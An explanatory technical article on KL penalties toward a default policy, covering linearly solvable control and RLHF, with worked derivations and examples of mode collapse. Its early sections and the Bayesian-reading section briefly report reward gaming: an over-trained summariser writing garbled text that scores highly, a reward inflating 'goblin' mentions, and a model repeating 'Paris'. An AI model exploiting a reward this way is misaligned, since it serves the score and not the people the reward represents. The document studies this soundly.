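# Relative-entropy penalties toward a default policy, in linearly solvable control and in reinforcement learning from human feedback

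## Policies, rewards and relative entropy

A relative-entropy penalty is a deduction from an agent's reward that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from a fixed default. Relative entropy, which measures this departure, is better known in machine learning as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In control theory, *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) showed that the penalty can turn the central equation of optimal decision-making, which is normally awkward to solve, into a linear one. People who train language models use the penalty to keep a model from starting to produce strange text as it learns to score well.

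In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a second model to predict which summaries people prefer, and used its output as the score. They then trained versions of the summariser to increase this score by different amounts, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little of this training improved the summaries. With more, people rated them less highly than the second model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The over-trained model's summaries were strange. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends in swearing. Its summaries of a post about a broken fridge and another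 about a saved password contain the same misspelled verb, the same row of question marks and much the same swearing. All three summaries still roughly convey the gist of the posts.

Chatbots drift too, usually in milder ways than that summarization model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and traces the rise mainly to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward was higher on average for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, yet during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that setting. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data.

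Unlike a repair of that kind, a penalty for drift works without anyone first finding the fault. It penalizes every departure from the model's earlier behaviour, including good ones, so training favours a departure only if it raises the score by more than the penalty. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied reasoning models whose reward comes from automatically checkable answers, and whose written reasoning can turn into seeming nonsense. Koller proved that this kind of training permits unlimited drift, and that nobody can constrain the drift without also constraining the expected reward.

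### Decisions in sequence

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r(s,a), which is a number, and moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

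In a maze, the states are places and the actions are turns. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text produced so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The transition is deterministic because the new token is always added to the end of the text. In the summarising experiment, the reward came once, when the summary was complete.

The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows π. (To keep the total finite, either the task ends at some point or later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones.) The optimal value V*(s) is the highest that any policy achieves, and for a task that ends it satisfies the Bellman equation:

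V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

The best total reward from a state is the immediate reward plus the expected best total from the next state, for whichever action makes that sum largest. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, use a maze to illustrate the difficulty. Whether left is better than right at one junction depends on which way the agent will turn at the next, which depends on the junction after that.

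The maximum is what makes the equation nonlinear. In a linear equation the unknowns appear only multiplied by constants and added together. If the policy is fixed, the value equations have exactly this form:

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ]

Without the maximum, a hundred states give a hundred linear equations in a hundred unknowns, which a computer can solve directly. If we restore the maximum, a junction whose two exits have values x and y has the larger of the two as its value, ignoring any immediate reward. Which linear equation applies therefore depends on the values we are solving for. Twenty such junctions allow 2²⁰ combinations of choices, a little over a million.

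Standard algorithms don't try all of these policies. Policy iteration, for example, solves the linear equations for an initial policy, switches to better actions wherever the solution reveals them, and repeats until the policy stops changing. It works, but a change of goal can change the best action everywhere, and the agent then has to repeat the process.

### Relative entropy

For two probability distributions π and π0 over the same outcomes x, the KL divergence of π from π0 is

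KL(π||π0) = Σ_x π(x) log( π(x) / π0(x) )

The relative entropy of a policy π from the default policy π0 is the average of log(π/π0) over outcomes drawn from π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Take a fair coin as the default, and suppose an agent bends it so that heads comes up with probability 0.27. Then

KL = 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.5) + 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.5) = −0.166 + 0.276 = 0.110 nats

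The heads term is negative because the bent coin produces heads less often than the fair one. Any single outcome, such as one response from a language model, can contribute a negative term, but the average under π can't be negative. Since ln t is never more than t − 1, the average under π of ln(π0/π) is at most the average of π0/π − 1, which is at most zero because the probabilities in π0 add up to one. The divergence is minus the average of ln(π0/π), so it is never negative. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical, so an agent that follows its default policy incurs no penalty.

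Relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions. If the average is taken over tosses of the fair coin instead, the same pair gives 0.119 nats. The difference is small here, but it can be much larger. A coin that never lands heads has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, from a fair coin, while the fair coin's divergence from it is infinite. In the direction the penalty uses, a policy that gives up something the default does half the time diverges from the default by 0.693 nats, and one that always does something the default does once in a million times diverges by ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats.

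That second penalty grows as the default probability shrinks and becomes infinite at zero, where no finite reward can make the outcome worthwhile. Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, defines the problem so that the agent may not use a transition if the default gives it probability zero. Language models rarely reach this limit. They usually give every token some probability, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, though the probability of a whole response can be extremely small.

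Most of the interesting cases involve sequences, and here the logarithm is a great convenience. The probability of a text y₁, y₂, …, y_T is a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it. The log of a ratio of products is a sum of log-ratios. Averaging that sum over texts drawn from π gives the chain rule:

KL(whole sequence) = Σ_t E_π [ KL( π(·|y₁…y_t₋₁) || π0(·|y₁…y_t₋₁) ) ]

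The divergence over a whole sequence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. For ten independent tosses of the bent coin, it is 1.10 nats. When the steps depend on each other, the expectation is taken over earlier steps drawn from π, not from the default, so a policy's early choices can also increase the divergence at later steps if they lead to situations where it differs more from the default.

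The chain rule also holds in an MDP with stochastic transitions. The probability of a path then includes factors P(s′|s,a), but these are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, so only the agent's choices are penalized. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* contains a similar theorem for control problems, showing that a penalty at each step and a single penalty on the whole path define equivalent problems.

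It also helps us judge how far the Reddit summariser had moved from its starting policy. Stiennon and colleagues label the model behind the gymnastics summary "KL 250". Summaries in that task had fewer than 48 tokens, so 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token. On (geometric) average, reinforcement learning had made the tokens the model chose around 180 times as likely as they were before.

### Training from human feedback

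That summariser was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want to produce the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters, drawn from a filtered set of about 123,000. Next, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one; the team released about 65,000 of these judgements. The developers use them to train a reward model, in this case a copy of the fine-tuned language model that outputs a single number as a score. It is trained so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts the odds that people prefer one to the other. Because the predictions depend only on this difference, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change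 them, as Zhao shows. In the last step, a fresh copy of the reference model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the copy to raise the score minus the KL penalty. The developers can then collect comparisons of the new model's responses and repeat the process.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for including the penalty in that last stage. It encourages the policy to keep exploring, where it might otherwise collapse onto a single kind of response. It also keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are somewhat reliable.

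### Signs and names

From here on the agent always maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π||π0)

where π0 is the default policy and the penalty weight β is the amount of reward the agent gives up per nat. A large β keeps the policy near the default. Control theorists mostly write the problem the other way up, minimising a cost plus the divergence with β equal to 1, and changing the sign of every cost and value translates their results.

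To illustrate the convention with the coin, suppose heads has a reward of −1, tails has a reward of 0 and β is 1. Leaving the coin fair yields −0.50. Ruling out heads avoids the negative reward but incurs a penalty of 0.693 nats, so it yields −0.69, which is worse than leaving the coin fair. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27 and yields −0.27 − 0.11 = −0.38. The 0.27, which comes from Todorov's slides, is the probability of heads under the tilted policy, the default reweighted by the exponential of reward over β.

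The default has several names. Piray and Daw call it the default policy. Todorov calls it the "uncontrolled" transition probabilities in the first paper and the passive dynamics in the later slides, meaning what the system does when nobody steers it. Piray and Daw give the example of a rocket falling with its thrusters off. Language-model developers call it the reference model or reference policy, and Zhao describes it as a "behavioral prior". Authors who treat control as a kind of statistical inference often call it just the "prior".

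A default policy and passive dynamics play the same role in the formula, but a default policy is a distribution over actions, while passive dynamics are a distribution over next states. The distinction disappears if each action leads with certainty to its own next state, as in a maze or in writing text one token at a time. If an action's outcome is random, the agent can no longer choose the distribution over next states freely, and Todorov's linear equation assumes that it can.

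## The one-step problem and its exact solution

Suppose an agent makes a single choice and then stops. It draws an outcome x from its policy π and receives the reward r(x). The outcome could be one toss of a coin or a whole response to a prompt. The best policy is then the one that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π||π0)

where E_π[r] is the average reward when outcomes come from π. A language model has far more possible responses than any computer could search through, but this problem has an exact solution that fits on one line.

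### Deriving the tilted policy

Zhao finds the solution with calculus, setting the derivative for each probability to zero while holding their sum at one. Another route needs only algebra, and it also gives the amount by which every other policy falls short. Start by writing down the answer, the tilted policy:

π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = E_0[exp(r/β)]

Here E_0 is the average under the default, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. (Z has to be finite, which it always is if the reward has an upper limit.) Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the two policies:

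r(x) = β log( π*(x)/π0(x) ) + β log Z

When we put this into J, the π0 terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π||π*)

The divergence on the right is zero for π* and positive for every other policy. So π* is the unique best policy, its value is β log Z, and any other policy falls short by exactly β KL(π||π*). Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, among the policies a neural network can represent, the best is the one with the smallest divergence from π*. Penalised training therefore amounts to fitting the network to a fixed target distribution, although nobody computes that target.

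The formula explains the earlier coin example, which also appears in Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009). With a reward of −1 for heads and β equal to 1, heads has weight 0.5 × e⁻¹ = 0.184 and tails has weight 0.5. Z is therefore 0.684, the probability of heads is 0.184/0.684 = 0.27, and the value is ln 0.684 = −0.38. The fair coin diverges from the tilted one by 0.12 nats, and the coin that always lands tails diverges by 0.31 nats. Each coin's penalized reward falls short of the optimal value by exactly its divergence.

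The best policy still produces heads sometimes, even though heads only lowers the agent's reward. If the agent raises the probability of heads from zero to a small p, it loses p in reward, but its penalty falls by roughly p log(1/p), which is larger when p is small enough. The same argument applies to any outcome with a finite reward that the default sometimes produces, so the tilted policy never rules out such an outcome.

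### What β controls

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The default gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the most probable response has the lowest reward. At β = 1 the weights are 0.6, 0.3e and 0.1e², which add up to about 2.15. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the third row of the table.

| β | Probabilities of the three responses | Expected reward | KL from default (nats) | Reward minus penalty |
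|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.54, 0.33, 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.002, 0.05, 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 1.44 |
| Close to 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.00 |

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and the policy returns to the default. As β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share all the probability in proportion to their default probabilities. The divergence rises toward minus the log of the default's probability of picking a best response, here ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Over the same range, β log Z rises from the default's average reward to the maximum reward, which is why people call it a soft maximum.

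Near the default, two approximations save the trouble of computing Z. Dymetman treats log Z as a function of 1/β, whose slope is the expected reward under the tilted policy and whose curvature is the variance of that reward. For a large β it follows that

reward gain ≈ Var(r)/β and KL ≈ Var(r)/(2β²)

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the default. The penalty, β times the KL, uses up half of the gain. In the example the variance is 0.45, so at β = 5 the formulas predict a gain of 0.09 at a divergence of 0.009 nats. The exact figures are 0.096 and 0.0098. At β = 0.25 the approximation breaks down badly. It predicts an expected reward of 2.3, which is more than the best response earns.

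### Budgets, entropy bonuses and trust regions

A KL budget lets the agent diverge from the default policy by up to a fixed number of nats without penalty. The tilted policies also maximize reward under this constraint. If some policy earned more reward than π* with no more divergence, it would also have a higher reward minus penalty, which is impossible because π* maximizes that quantity. Each tilted policy is therefore the best policy for a budget equal to its own divergence, and β is what economists call the shadow price, the extra reward per nat from a slightly larger budget. With a budget of 0.30 nats in the three-response problem, another hundredth of a nat adds about 0.01 of reward. At 2.02 nats it adds a quarter of that, and above 2.30 nats it adds nothing.

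To choose a penalty weight β that gives a desired amount of drift, a developer has to know the scale of the rewards, which a divergence budget doesn't require. Doubling every reward leaves the policy unchanged under a fixed budget, but under a fixed β it gives the policy that β/2 gave before, so the same β can lead to very different amounts of drift under two reward models. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that the first paper to train language models on human feedback picked a target divergence and had a controller adjust β to reach it. When there are many prompts, a single β lets the policy diverge most on those where divergence brings the most reward, whereas a separate budget for each prompt allows the same drift on every prompt.

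An entropy bonus rewards an agent for randomness. Entropy is the average of −log π under π, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative of the KL divergence into this entropy plus the average of log π0 under π. If the default is uniform, the second term is constant, so an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward the uniform policy. In the three-response problem, a uniform default gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 at β = 1, because the default no longer favours the first response. For a language model, a uniform default would generate random strings of tokens, so an entropy bonus encourages variety but not fluency.

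In a trust region, the default is the policy from the previous update. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same formula for this case as for a fixed reference model, but here the updates compound. Each exact update multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, so after k updates the policy is proportional to π0 exp(kr/β). Four updates at β = 1 take the three-response policy to the row for β = 0.25, and with further updates it converges on the best response. A trust region therefore slows the policy's movement away from π0 without limiting the total distance, as a fixed default would. When training is short, that may make little difference. In the comments on the forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, Jacob Hilton suggests that developers could drop the fixed penalty if they use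 a well-tuned PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that already restrains each update.

Developers can also reverse the divergence and charge for KL(π0||π), usually called the forward KL. (The reverse KL is the usual penalty, KL(π||π0).) A forward penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives up anything the default does. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive its optimum:

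π(x) = β π0(x) / (Λ − r(x))

Λ is a number above the highest reward that must be found numerically so that the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.25 the three responses get about 0.07, 0.07 and 0.85. The worst response keeps 0.07, compared with 0.002 under the usual penalty, because its probability now falls inversely with the reward gap instead of exponentially.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that even with a forward penalty, the policy uses the leading strategy almost every time once that strategy's advantage is large enough relative to β. If the default uses each of two strategies half the time, reducing the worse one to 1% takes a reward gap of about 50β with a forward penalty and about 4.6β with the usual one. This slower decline helps preserve variety but doesn't always improve performance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions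 on a small Qwen model learning mathematics and got better results with the usual one, probably because the forward penalty kept the model's answers more random than the task required.

### The Bayesian reading

The tilted policy has the same form as a posterior in Bayes' rule, which is the prior probability of a hypothesis times the likelihood of the evidence, divided by a constant. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that penalised training should be understood this way. They treat the default as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and training as variational inference, which approximates a posterior by fitting the closest distribution a given model can represent.

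Without a penalty, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The forum post, which presents the same argument, describes a language model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". Extra mentions earned nothing, yet the model learned to write "Paris" as often as it could. Korbak and colleagues also point to a method that minimises a different divergence, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning and works about as well. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the job, because maximising reward fails unless a divergence is included, and a divergence can be minimised successfully without maximising reward at all.

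Their derivation introduces an event, "optimality", whose likelihood given the text x is exp(r(x)). A probability can't exceed one, so the derivation assumes that rewards are never positive. It also sets β to 1. Neither assumption matters much for the algebra. In the three-response problem, we can subtract 2 from every reward without changing the best policy, which gives likelihoods of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Bayes' rule then gives the same probabilities as before, 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

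The likelihood is harder to interpret. If the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, as in Korbak and colleagues' example, then when β is 1 the posterior is exactly what the default would write given that the result is inoffensive. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't provide such a probability, because only the differences between its scores are meaningful. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 also raises each likelihood to the fourth power, as if four independent sources had supplied the same evidence. In ordinary inference the data determine how strong the evidence is, but here a developer decides, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such choices.

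Treating the default as a prior is more contentious. A prior usually describes uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, whereas the default describes how often a model writes each text. One commenter on the forum post objects that the best action is not random, that developers who want variety should reward it directly, and that staying close to the original distribution is "more of a hack". Another replies that human feedback may never be reliable on hard questions, so if the original model predicts the world well, feedback that only selects among its predictions is safer than feedback that can change the model arbitrarily. They disagree about whether the model is meant to make decisions, which requires one good action in each situation, or to represent a range of possible texts, which requires the whole distribution.

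The claim that training degenerates without a divergence penalty now looks weaker. The RLHF Book lecture shows a run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained for about a million episodes with β set to zero. The reward climbed, the divergence rose and then fluctuated, and the lecture describes the result as healthy. That run used automatically checkable rewards, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so it doesn't settle whether the claim holds for human feedback. The equivalence between penalised training and approximate inference is exact, but it holds in both directions, so it can't show which description is correct.

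Korbak and colleagues also say they can't yet explain why expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. The approximations for small departures offer a partial explanation. Eliminating β from them gives a reward gain of about √(2 Var(r) KL) for the best policy at each divergence. If rewards under the default policy are normally distributed, this relation is exact at any divergence. But a policy partway through training need not be the best one at its divergence, so the formula gives an upper limit on the reward gain and doesn't predict how the gain changes during training.

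### Loss of variety

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving variety. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and come close to the opposite conclusion. Dividing the tilted probabilities of two responses removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [ π0(y₁)/π0(y₂) ] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

Suppose the default is equally likely to write either of two poems, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. At β = 0.02, the tilted policy writes the higher-scoring poem 148 times as often. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is more than 10⁴³. Few people would care about a difference of 0.1 between two poems, and the reward model's error may well be larger. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* includes a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, based on the fact that the tilted policy gives every response a nonzero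 probability. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can still be negligible, as it is for the lower-scoring poem at β = 0.001.

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their odds are the same as under the default policy, for any β. Training therefore leaves an unusual correct answer as unusual relative to the common correct answer as it was before. If the rewards differ, some value of β may make a given pair equally likely (0.91 for the second and third responses in the three-response problem), but no single value does this for every pair.

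GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1. Across a range of penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary penalised runs ended up with a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The formula explains only part of this result. It predicts that the odds between 1 and 2 stay the same, so a run that begins with both answers and ends with one has moved away from the optimum. The minority of runs that settled on 2 reversed the original preference. Something in the training process must therefore be adding to the concentration on a single answer.

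Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the target. It picks one good response as an anchor, then raises the reward of every other response above a quality threshold by just enough to cancel its lower default probability. The tilted policy then gives all of these responses the same probability. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs learned to produce both about equally often. The gains on open-ended chat prompts were small. MARA averaged 4.14 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, against 3.96 for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, with a standard error of about 0.24 on each figure.

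MARA also gives up some of the penalty's protection. Above the threshold, the default no longer influences which responses the policy prefers, so a garbled text that the reward model overrates becomes as likely as a fluent one that deserves its high score. This matters a lot when the reward is an estimate of human preferences, but little when a program can verify the answer.

### Rewards that are only right or wrong

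Many reasoning models learn from a binary reward, which is 1 if a program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Dymetman shows that this simplifies the formulas. The tilted policy multiplies the odds of a valid answer by exp(1/β) and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the valid answers. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the default with its invalid answers removed. The policy's divergence from the default approaches −log A, where A is the probability that the default gives a valid answer. When A is 0.1, this limit is 2.30 nats.

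These formulas also show that the success rate a given β produces depends on the default. To get 90% valid answers, developers need β = 0.23 if the default's answers are valid 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if they are valid half the time. If they reuse 0.23 on the better model, the target's rate of valid answers rises to nearly 99%. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the success rate they want and calculate β from it, which requires estimating A from a batch of the default's answers.

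Training with binary rewards seems to reduce variety among correct answers considerably, although in theory it should not. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of problems with many valid solutions, such as colouring a graph or writing a short program, in which the checking program also identifies which solution the model found. For Qwen2.5-3B, training lowered the chance that two correct answers to the same problem used different solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. The model initially solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, but after one kind of training it did so for as few as 22. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in all 1,024 attempts at a set of graph-colouring problems, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. The training comparisons varied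 the objective and not β, so they show that variety fell but not how much of the loss a penalty would have prevented.

Dymetman's explanation is that a network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Training then selects among imperfect policies, and when β is small it selects almost entirely by success rate. One of the paper's examples compares two such policies. The first gives valid answers 93% of the time and spreads them much as the filtered model does. The second is valid 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the time. Calculated from the example's probabilities, the second policy's divergence from the default is 0.78 nats larger than the first's. Its validity rate is 5 points higher, which outweighs the extra penalty when β is below about 0.064.

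A larger example uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as valid if the first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token after seeing only the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model's distribution. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, while the filtered model gives about 49% to the other six valid sequences. At β = 0.1, training put 97% on 000 alone.

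The policy's inability to represent the filtered model can't explain that last step. Even this restricted policy could always start and end with 0 and choose any middle token. It would then produce 000, 010 and 020, all valid, and diverge less from the default than a policy that only produces 000. It would therefore score higher on reward minus penalty, but gradient ascent, which improves the policy in small steps, failed to find it. Dymetman reports a similar failure after removing the restriction. The policy could then match the filtered model, but it still collapsed for small β. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

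Research on training dynamics may explain such failures. When a model learns from its own samples, a solution that starts slightly more likely than the others is sampled and reinforced more often, which makes it more likely still. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that as a solution's chance of appearing shrinks toward zero, so does its expected effect on the next update, which makes it hard for the model to recover that solution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward itself. On that account, a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. This fits the runs with 1 and 2, where the model collapsed even though the optimum left the odds unchanged.

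A larger β restrains the policy more strongly but can lower accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps declining without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers accuracy on the training problems. This trade-off is better when the original model is already capable. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of training on mathematics problems but left accuracy substantially lower. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of the divergence and found that a larger β sharply reduced the direction it penalised, while the forward KL, which rises when a model stops doing things the default did, fell much more slowly. A model can therefore score low on the usual measure of drift and still have lost considerable variety.

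Some researchers would rather change how training approaches the target. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety to reinforcement learning minimising the reverse KL to its target, which penalises a policy only slightly for ignoring parts of that target. They train directly toward the filtered model with other divergences, and Dymetman, a co-author, reports that those closer to the forward KL keep more variety but lose some accuracy. This differs from using a forward KL penalty toward the default, under which GX-Chen and colleagues found that the policy can also collapse. The forward KL to the filtered model becomes infinite if the policy drops any valid answer that the default could give, so it directly discourages the narrowing that d'Aliberti and colleagues measured. But when a model cannot match the target exactly, minimising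 this divergence can leave it giving many invalid answers. In the three-token example, the restricted policy that minimises it is valid 39% of the time, barely better than the default's 35%.

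## How the penalty makes the Bellman equation linear

The tilted policy solves a single choice exactly. In a sequence of choices, the reward for moving to a state includes everything the agent can earn from there on, which it doesn't know until it has solved the rest of the problem. Todorov's 2006 construction turns this problem into a set of linear equations by changing what the agent chooses.

### Choosing where to go next

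In a linearly solvable MDP, or LMDP, the agent doesn't pick an action. It picks the probabilities of the next states directly, replacing the passive dynamics p(s′|s) with another distribution u(s′|s). Its reward for the step is then

r(s) − β KL( u(·|s) || p(·|s) )

The state reward r(s) can be any function of the state. The agent cannot make transitions that have probability zero under the passive dynamics. This restriction keeps the divergence finite and, as Todorov points out in the 2009 paper, also prevents the agent from jumping straight to the goal.

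The 2006 paper interprets the penalty as an expected payment. Before each step, the agent sets a price for every possible next state, equal to β times the log of u/p. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects money if the price is negative. With β equal to 1, an agent that biases a fair coin to land heads 27% of the time pays 0.38 for each tail and collects 0.62 for each head, so its penalty is 0.11 per toss.

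This gives the agent an unusual amount of power. Todorov (2025), in *Dynamical System Optimization*, puts several families of decision problem into one framework, and only the LMDP doesn't fit easily. To derive it from an MDP with ordinary actions, Todorov has to define an MDP in which the action is the next state. Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, keep ordinary actions and instead assume that every reweighting of the default transitions has a policy that produces it, as is true in a deterministic environment.

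### Where the maximum disappears

The Bellman equation for the soft value V is

V(s) = max over u of { r(s) + Σ_s′ u(s′|s) [ V(s′) − β log( u(s′|s)/p(s′|s) ) ] }

For now, suppose we already know V at the next states. The sum is then the one-step problem again, with the passive dynamics as the default and V(s′) as the reward. Its solution is the default reweighted by exp(V(s′)/β). This exponential is the desirability z(s′), so the best transition probabilities are

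u*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) z(s′) / G(s), with G(s) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s) z(s′)

The same rearrangement that gave every policy's shortfall in the one-step problem now gives

V(s) = max over u of { r(s) + β log G(s) − β KL( u(·|s) || u*(·|s) ) }

This is the step at which the maximum disappears. The agent's choice affects only the last term, which is never positive and is zero when u equals u*. We can therefore drop the maximum and the last term together:

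V(s) = r(s) + β log G(s)

This equation still contains a logarithm. Dividing by β and taking the exponential of both sides removes it:

z(s) = exp(r(s)/β) Σ_s′ p(s′|s) z(s′)

This equation is linear in z. At a goal or other terminal state, z is fixed at exp(r/β), where r is the final reward. The derivation uses no approximation, but the solution is optimal for the penalised problem, not the unpenalised one.

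In an ordinary MDP, the linear equation for the value of a junction with two exits depends on which exit is better. In an LMDP where the passive dynamics take each exit half the time, the junction's desirability is the average of the exits' desirabilities, times a constant that depends on the reward, whichever exit is better.

In the formula for u*, the factor z(s′) depends only on the destination s′. The current state matters only through the passive dynamics and the normalising constant, so one number per state is enough to describe the whole optimal policy.

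The exponential trick is much older than the LMDP. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) traces it to physics. Fleming and Mitter first applied it to control, for systems that move continuously, and Kappen generalised their idea. Todorov started from the same earlier results, independently of Kappen, and looked for a version that would work for arbitrary dynamics in discrete steps. The identity behind that version had already appeared in work on Bayesian posteriors. According to Dvijotham and Todorov, the earlier results had remained a mathematical curiosity for over 30 years, and nobody had used them to solve control problems.

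### Two states by hand

Suppose a system has two states and a goal. From state 1, the passive dynamics stay put or move to state 2, with probability 1/2 each. From state 2, they move back to state 1 or on to the goal, again with probability 1/2 each. Each step taken before reaching the goal has a reward of −1, the goal itself has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The goal's desirability is exp(0) = 1, so the linear equations are

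z₁ = e⁻¹ ( ½ z₁ + ½ z₂ )

z₂ = e⁻¹ ( ½ z₁ + ½ )

Half of e⁻¹ is 0.184. The first equation gives z₁ = (0.184/0.816) z₂ = 0.225 z₂. Substituting this into the second gives z₂ = 0.192, so z₁ = 0.043. Their logarithms are the soft values, −1.65 for state 2 and −3.14 for state 1. If the agent followed the passive dynamics, it would take four steps on average from state 2 and six from state 1, so the values would be −4 and −6.

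From state 2, the agent moves to the goal with probability 1/(1 + 0.043) = 0.96. From state 1, it moves to state 2 with probability 0.82. It departs less from the default policy in state 1 because staying there wastes only one step, while falling back from state 2 wastes at least two. Starting from state 1, the controlled agent takes 2.32 steps on average and incurs 0.82 in penalties, for a total of 3.14. An agent that always moved toward the goal would take only two steps but would incur a penalty of 0.69 nats on each, for a total of 3.39.

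*A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) gives an interpretation of z that holds whenever no reward is positive. If a walker follows the passive dynamics and survives each step with probability exp(r/β), the desirability of a state is the probability that a walker starting there reaches the goal alive. In the example, the walker survives each step with probability 0.37. From state 2, the direct route succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.37 ≈ 0.184, and all longer routes together add only 0.008.

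Changing β moves the solution between the passive dynamics and the fastest route:

| β | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Chance of moving from 1 to 2 | Chance of moving from 2 to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | −6.00 | −4.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −4.63 | −2.80 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 1 | −3.14 | −1.65 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | −2.34 | −1.17 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Close to 0 | −2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

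*Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) calls this parameter a temperature, by analogy with physics, because a high value makes behaviour more random.

### One linear solve

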